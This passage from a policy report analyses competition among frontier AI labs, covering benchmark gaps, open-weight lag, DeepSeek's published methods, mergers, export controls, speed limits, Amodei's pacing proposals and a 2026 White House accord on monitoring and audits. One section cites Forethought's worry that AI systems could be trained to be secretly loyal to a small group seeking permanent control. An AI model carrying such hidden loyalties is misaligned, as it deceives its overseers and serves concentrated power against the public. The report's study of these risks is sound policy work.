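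| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 0.3 |
| March 5, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 2.4 |
| April 23, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 5.0 |
| June 9, 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | 0.3 |

The gap has grown and shrunk without a clear trend. It was widest in April, when GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and almost disappeared seven weeks later. The margins of error for the two leading models overlap on every date, so some of the changes in which model leads may not be real.

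Artificial Analysis's index also shows a close race at the top. By July 17, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In June, the next model had been Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, four points behind, so Anthropic led its nearest rival by at least four points. The July launches cut that lead to one. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newest model second.

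On these figures, neither leading lab could pause for the six months of control work in Bostrom's example and expect to stay ahead. But the figures cover only released models. According to a speaker on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight lag is the gap between the frontier and the best model that anyone can download. It matters more for misuse than for the race between leading developers. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025, and found a lag of four months, or 8 points, for January to May 2026.

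Epoch AI's method makes the lag look short. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the scores are uncertain enough, an open model can therefore count as having caught up with an older leader even when it is probably worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew from four months to six.

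Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart (own calculation). An open-weight developer progressing at OpenAI's speed over that period would need about as long to close the gap.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones also vary by benchmark. On Artificial Analysis's index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.2 scores below Gemini 3 Pro, which took the lead seven months before GLM-5.2 was released (own calculation).

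Developers can train a model to score well on well-known tests, and they may do this more with open-weight models. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling a four-month lag would make it about eight months. The private tests may overstate the gap a little, because the testers sometimes run open models through outside companies whose versions perform worse.

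Later estimates for particular skills are also longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about 7 months in September 2026 on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, and 6 to 7 months in October for cyberattack and defence skills. These figures suggest that defenders have more than four months before a new cyber capability becomes freely available. They don't prove that the overall lag has grown since May, because they measure different things.

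### What did DeepSeek publish, and who used it?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering), but kept the methods secret. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that o1's release was enough to show rivals that the approach worked, so they knew where to direct their effort.

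R1 is therefore an example of catching up without a published method, at least for the most important step. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the o1 figure is very uncertain. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine learning tasks, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up with the frontier.

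DeepSeek then published far more than OpenAI had. Its January 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, explains how a model can learn to reason by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check. It describes the rewards and the order of the training stages. DeepSeek also released the model's weights, but not the training data or the full training code.

Other groups reproduced parts of DeepSeek's work at very different scales. In the TinyZero project, researchers at Berkeley got a small model to develop similar behaviour on an arithmetic game. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the Open-R1 project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the method to a 32-billion-parameter model. *DAPO* (2025), their paper, reported that the basic version fell well short of DeepSeek's result until they changed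 it.

The TinyZero team showed that the central idea was cheap to test, but a model that can play an arithmetic game is far from the frontier. ByteDance was already a developer and had the resources to compete. The published recipe left out enough that even a well-equipped team had to do its own research.

The existing open models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs were more immediately useful to smaller groups. The table shows some of the results Epoch AI reports.

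| Model | Parameters active at once | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. The smallest model did only slightly better than that. A group that could run the 32-billion-parameter model would get most of R1's ability in mathematics without repeating R1's training. But it would be using DeepSeek's work, and would still need its own computing power and research to build a better model.

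Some companies did enter after DeepSeek's success. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, writes that some Chinese labs with top benchmark results only began building general-purpose models after DeepSeek, and that many Chinese companies needed only six months to roughly match the best open models (quoted in Willison, 2025). This is some of the best evidence that the number of competitors rose, but it doesn't show whether the new labs needed DeepSeek's paper, its weights or just its example, which persuaded managers and investors that a Chinese lab could succeed.

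All nine developers in the June 2026 table, the ones closest to the frontier, had been training language models before January 2025. None of them started because of R1, though it may have helped some get closer to the frontier. Labs that started after R1 had had less than 18 months to catch up by June 2026, and some may have moved closer since.

### Do developers that publish stay close to one another?

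Several Chinese developers publish technical reports and open weights, so they can use one another's methods. Moonshot's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model is direct evidence that a developer used a rival's published method. It describes a design similar to DeepSeek-V3's, including DeepSeek's technique for reducing the memory a model needs.

If methods circulate freely, developers with similar computing power should have models of similar quality. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates to compare three models from late 2025 with two closed American models from earlier that year.

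| Model | Estimated training computation, in 10²⁴ operations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 4.2 | 146.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 146.6 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 4.4 | 143.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 66 | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 (SpaceXAI) | 500 | 147.1 |

The three Chinese models used almost the same amount of computation and were within three points of one another. The order then changed, and by June 2026 Z.ai had the best model of the three developers and DeepSeek the worst. DeepSeek may have lost its lead because rivals could read its papers.

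Publication may have narrowed the gaps, but other explanations also fit the pattern. All three developers face the same American limits on buying chips, can hire from the same pool of people, and may have trained on outputs from the same American models. There is also no comparable group of Chinese developers that kept its methods secret.

The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they suggest that methods matter a great deal. Grok 4 apparently used over 100 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3.2 but scored only half a point higher. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. A lab like SpaceXAI, which has plenty of chips but weaker methods, could gain a lot from a rival's publications. They would help an existing competitor catch up, as with the second-placed lab in the earlier example of computing power and efficiency.

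### Who has the computing power to use a new method?

A published method can help large developers more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why AI training had become so much more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. These improvements accounted for only a small part of the gain that earlier researchers had estimated.

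They then compared an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer at several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. Most of the progress they could explain came from this change of design. Small models had therefore improved much more slowly than the overall estimates implied. They extrapolated the result for the largest models from smaller experiments, and the period they studied ended before reasoning models arrived.

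Publishing a method like this can widen some gaps. Suppose it doubles training efficiency for a group with 1 unit of computing power, and its benefit doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. A lab with 100 units then gets an eightfold benefit, so once both adopt the method, its effective computing power rises from 100 to 400 times the small group's (own calculation). Two large labs with similar computing power would get almost the same benefit. If only one of them had the method before, publishing it would move the other closer to that lab and further ahead of the small group.

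The transformer's history fits this. Google published it in 2017, and as Arbel and Tokson point out, OpenAI used it to overtake Google in generative AI. OpenAI was then a small lab, so the publication helped bring a new developer to the frontier. But OpenAI had existed since 2015, and it needed a lot of money and computing power before it could use the method to take the lead.

Methods that work with little computation should make entry easier. The OECD says that open-source development has lowered entry costs and reduced users' dependence on a few providers. This may help explain the rise to 47 developers, most of which are not at the economic frontier. But the OECD is making a judgement about the market and doesn't estimate how many of the 47 would be missing without open source.

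### What else could have helped followers catch up?

Computing power is the main alternative to publication as an explanation for which developers are at the frontier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. In the same analysis, Epoch AI suggests that the overall gap in computing power has not changed much, and that this is why Chinese labs have not fallen far behind. Its estimate of the overall gap is tentative because data on total computing budgets are scarce and the gap in computation for individual training runs has grown somewhat.

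If that is right, much of the steady lag needs no special explanation, because a follower that improves as fast as the leader stays the same distance behind whether or not anyone publishes.

Money also helps explain why the frontier was crowded in the summer of 2026. Two of the four labs that passed 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, Meta and SpaceXAI, belong to American companies that can afford enormous data centres. But money is not enough, because Google, which also has huge resources, was not among the six labs above 50 in July.

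Ideas also move when people change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of the two leading developers within five years. Its rise depended more on skilled people and investors than on published papers. In other cases, staff moves may help the leaders. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

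A follower can also learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it, by collecting the model's answers and training on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this and, according to Arbel and Tokson, reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer R1's reasoning to another model.

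Epoch AI considers this the most convincing explanation of how labs with little computing power keep up, and guesses that it makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If it cut the computation a follower needed to a third, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still be 3.3 times behind (own calculation). The evidence is weak because the savings vary greatly between tests, and smaller models lose some of the original's abilities.

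Epoch AI thinks copying published methods probably does less to help followers catch up. Leaders can read their followers' papers too, so both benefit. A follower also has to find out which parts of a method matter and then train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could look up what works.

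Finally, several labs may have the same idea at about the same time. Researchers had long suspected that giving a model more time to think would help, so DeepSeek might have built a reasoning model without the example of o1. Such cases are hard to tell from copying because in both cases a similar model appears a few months later.

### What happened when the leaders published less?

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or methods, and other leading American developers also became more secretive. If publication were the main thing keeping competitors close, gaps should have widened after that.

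The gaps did seem to widen at first. The speaker on ChinaTalk, some time after November 2023, said that research had moved behind closed doors, that no open model came near GPT-4 and that the gap was growing. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on the tasks in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, and the first to do so was Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters. But Anthropic had overtaken GPT-4 by then, and developers matched later advances much faster. The table compares several advances.

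| Advance | Were the methods public? | How soon others came close |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | No | Another developer took the lead after 352 days |
| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | No | DeepSeek-R1 came after four months |
| R1 (DeepSeek, 2025) | Mostly | Many Chinese companies neared the best open models in about six months |
| AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind) | Partly | A small academic team came close within seven months |

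Developers following secret advances were not consistently slower than those following published ones. This is weak evidence, because some advances are harder to reproduce than others and the standard for coming close differs between rows. But it does show that keeping methods secret doesn't guarantee a long lead.

Secrecy may still have slowed followers down. Without it, rivals might have matched GPT-4 in six months instead of almost a year. The dates alone can't show how secrecy affected the gaps, because when the leaders stopped publishing, investment in AI was growing quickly and Meta and several Chinese developers were releasing more. A follower that lost access to OpenAI's methods could read DeepSeek's instead, so the total amount of useful published research may not have fallen.

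### Engineered mice and the effect of free access

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) measures the effect of openness more directly in another field, medical research on genetically engineered mice. DuPont held patents on some of the engineering techniques and had placed conditions on how academics could use and share the mice. In the late 1990s, agreements between DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health made access much easier for academics.

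The agreements covered only some kinds of engineered mice, so Murray and colleagues could compare research on the covered and uncovered kinds before and after access changed. A general rise in interest in mouse research should have benefited both groups. Research on the mice with easier access drew in more new researchers and branched into more new topics. The easier access did not lead scientists to create fewer new kinds of engineered mice.

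This is good evidence that access itself caused new people to enter, which none of the comparisons between AI developers can establish. The study doesn't measure whether the leading teams became closer to one another. It also concerns a research tool that scientists could use directly, so giving them access was more like releasing open weights than publishing a training method.

How many entrants free access brings in should depend on their other costs. Suppose that discovering a method costs $10 million. If a group needs only $1 million of computing power to use it, publication cuts the group's total cost from $11 million to $1 million, or 91 percent. If the group instead needs a $100 million training run, publication cuts the total from $110 million to $100 million, or only 9 percent (own calculation). The first case resembles that of a university laboratory that could keep mice, and the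 second that of a company trying to build a frontier model.

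## Which policies change the number of competitors, and which change the gap?

A lab can change an AI race by publishing its methods or keeping them secret. Governments can also change it by allowing mergers, licensing new developers, restricting chip sales, building AI themselves or limiting how fast all labs develop AI. The table gives this report's own assessment of the likely direct effects of seven measures.

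| Measure | Number of competitors | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | Falls by one | Widens if the top two merge, may narrow if followers merge |
| Joint national project | Falls to one within the country | May widen or narrow between countries |
| Entry licensing | Stops rising or rises more slowly | Usually unchanged at the top |
| Chip export controls | Unchanged in total, but fewer foreign labs near the frontier | Widens between countries, unchanged between domestic labs |
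| Secrecy about methods | Fewer entrants, if methods are all they lack | Widens if the leader has the best methods |
| Public developer | Rises by one | Unchanged unless it reaches the top two |
| Common rule on speed | Unchanged | Similar between covered labs, but other labs catch up |

### Which labs merge

Suppose four labs have capabilities of 10, 9, 8 and 7. Any merger of two labs leaves three, but the effect on the gap between the leader and its nearest rival depends on which two merge. If a merged lab is at least as capable as the better of the two, a merger of the top two widens the gap from 1 to at least 2. A merger of the second and third creates a lab no further behind the leader than the second lab was, and pooling chips and staff may bring it level.

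The table shows the risk under Armstrong and colleagues' rule for a race in which every team knows every team's capability (own calculations). Enmity is 0.5, and one point of capability in the table equals 0.1 in their model.

| Merger | Gap if the new lab only matches its better half | Risk | Gap if the new lab gains a point | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 80% | | |
| First and second | 2 | 60% | 3 | 40% |
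| Second and third | 1 | 80% | 0 | 100% |
| Third and fourth | 1 | 80% | 1 | 80% |

The 100 percent figure is extreme because the rule assumes that the slightest advantage wins the race. But a competition authority that only counted labs would treat all three mergers alike, even though one can halve the risk and another can raise it.

Having fewer labs may also matter in itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms shift towards speed when more of them divide a fixed pool of resources. A merger reverses this shift because the merged firm keeps both firms' chips. They also find that consolidation can improve welfare, but only in some environments.

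An earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), gives a different result. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Merging four labs into two would therefore make the race more dangerous, and only a merger into one would remove the danger. It also matters whether a merger removes the most reckless player, because that player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium.

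### Licences, chips and secrecy

If developers need a licence to train a powerful system, fewer can enter the race. Licensing rarely changes the gap between the top two developers, because most entrants start well behind them. The benefit is that there are fewer labs that might be reckless, and fewer parties that would have to accept an agreement. But licences also protect the labs that already have them. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

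Chip export controls affect the gap between countries. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Amodei considered China several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity. He expected the critical period for building very powerful AI to fall within those years. The controls don't change the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, which were almost level in June 2026. But they could give both companies more time to slow down together before a Chinese lab overtakes them.

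Keeping methods secret widens the gap if the leader's advantage comes from those methods. Hiding capabilities as well would make it harder for labs to slow down for each other, but a lab can keep its methods private and still let outsiders check how capable its systems are.

### A public developer and limits on resources

A government could set up its own developer and tell it to put safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such a project could make private competitors more cautious too. One possible reason is that losing to a careful rival is less bad. If a private lab expects, for example, a 60 percent chance of catastrophe when a reckless rival wins but only 10 percent when the public developer wins, it has less reason to cut corners to beat the public developer.

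A public developer can also narrow the gap at the top without adding risk. Suppose two private labs have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, with public information and an enmity of 0.5. The risk is 60 percent. If another private lab enters at 0.95, the risk rises to 90 percent. If a public lab that never gives up any safety enters at 0.95 instead, the risk stays at 60 percent, because the leader still only has to guard against the private lab at 0.8 (own calculations). The risk in this model therefore depends on the leader's gap over the nearest rival willing to give up safety.

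Limits on computing power are harder to judge. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a limit could backfire in an industry with few firms by leaving less computing power for safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. If the support went mainly to followers, it would also narrow the gap with the leader.

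### One Western project

The largest possible merger would combine all the Western labs. Hadshar and Davidson consider this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note. A single project would end racing between Western companies, but they think the gain might be modest. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competing labs also have some reasons to be safe, such as attracting customers who want safer systems.

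Pooling the West's chips could widen or narrow the gap with China. It might speed up Western progress and give the West a longer lead, which it could use to slow down later, when the danger is greater. But a large project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own labs. The table starts with a Western lead of eight months and shows the lead after two years at various hypothetical speeds (own calculations).

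| Western project | China | Western lead, in months of progress at the original speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | No change | 14 |
| 25% faster | 25% faster | 8 |
| 10% slower | No change | 5.6 |
| 10% slower | 25% faster | −0.4 |

In the second row, the capability gap stays the same, but China now moves faster, so it needs only 6.4 months to cover the gap. In the last row, China is slightly ahead.

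A longer lead would not guarantee a pause either. If a government created the project to beat China, slowing down might be politically harder. Theft could also eliminate the lead. A single project might have fewer systems to defend and better government protection, but Forethought expects it would attract more serious attacks. It finds the overall effect on security unclear.

### The case against concentration

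Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. With no competitor, the project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have less access to advanced AI. It would also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control.

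A single project would also remove rival labs, which have the expertise to detect abuses and a reason to expose them. Forethought is particularly worried that someone could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. If each of four rivals independently had a 30 percent chance of exposing such a scheme, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 76 percent (own calculation).

Supporters could reply that a government can build checks into the project, such as limits on its legal powers and a requirement to let many companies sell access to its models. Forethought agrees that this would help but considers such checks less robust than competition, because a government can reverse its own policy. Power might also become concentrated even if there are several labs, in which case merging them would do less additional harm. Forethought calls the whole question very unclear.

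Most race models leave out these drawbacks because they include only the risk of a catastrophe. A merger that lowers that risk in such a model may therefore still be a bad idea.

### One lab's restraint and a rule for all

A speed rule that applies to all labs can make a race safer without reducing the number of competitors or widening the gap. Gan compares such a rule with one lab slowing down alone. The comparison starts from the main scenario, which has three evenly matched labs, a research share of 50 percent and a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

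| Research share of a lab that slows down | Rivals' share if it slows alone | Probability of catastrophe if it slows alone | Probability if a rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A lab that acts alone achieves only 27 to 30 percent of the reduction that a rule for all three labs would bring. When it slows to 0.06 percent, most of that reduction comes from its own system adding almost no danger. The probability would fall to 61 percent even if its rivals didn't react, and their slowing down lowers it by only another four points. The careful lab's chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent (own calculations).

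If one lab slows down, its rivals may even speed up. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of n labs makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times the business that each lab keeps anyway. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. The threshold is three times that business with three labs and 15 times with five, so one lab's slowdown is less likely to slow the others when there are more labs. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, by contrast, competitors should slow down too if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, according to UChicago Harris.

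Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge by all the labs would not hold, because once everyone had slowed down, each lab would gain by speeding up again. Even a moderate binding rule can help. The best rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to that of employees, to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

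Anthropic committed to the first step. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Evaluators don't slow anyone down by themselves, but they could reveal hidden progress and make a later limit on speed easier to enforce. Amodei says some of the coordination in the second step is legally difficult and would need government support.

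Of the nine developers closest to the frontier in Epoch AI's June 2026 scores, the second step would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, but not Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Alibaba was the closest of those four to the leader, about eight points behind, or eight to nine months at OpenAI's recent pace. On Artificial Analysis's index, Moonshot was only three points behind the leader in July.

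Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's lead. The July score makes that less certain, although public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are.

If the Chinese labs continue at full speed, the labs that agree to slow down can delay their own progress by no more than their lead without being overtaken. With an eight-month lead, they could go at half speed for 16 months before a Chinese lab caught up, which would give them eight extra months for safety work (own calculation). Amodei hopes for an extra year or two.

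Slower progress in China would give labs elsewhere more time. If Chinese labs moved at two thirds of full speed, the others could go at half speed for four years and gain two years for safety work (own calculation). According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei wants restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop rivals from training on American models' outputs without permission. Chinese labs that learn from American models might also slow down when American labs do.

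The Americans could not count on an agreement with China to give them this time. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. President Trump also rejected a slowdown.

A speed limit would also tend to preserve the order of the labs it covers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A follower such as Meta might reasonably see the limit as a way to keep it behind. The limit could allow followers to catch up, but this would make the race closer and raise the reward for secretly breaking the rule.

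### The White House Accord and later proposals

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

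The Accord covers the same five American developers as Amodei's second step would, and leaves out the same four Chinese ones. But it doesn't remove a competitor or limit any developer's speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. A company could therefore look for a lenient auditor.

In Gan's model, the audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If all three labs put 25 percent of their computing power into safety instead of 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the probability is 4 percent.

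Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their successors), and pacing. He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Amodei presents the five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. But thezvi also argues that Anthropic's own strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts part of this criticism, saying that a leading company has more power to spread good safety practices but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

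American legislation could bind OpenAI and Anthropic to a speed limit, but it would not directly bind DeepSeek or Moonshot. Amodei's November proposal therefore still relies on export controls to protect the lead over China while the American labs slow down.
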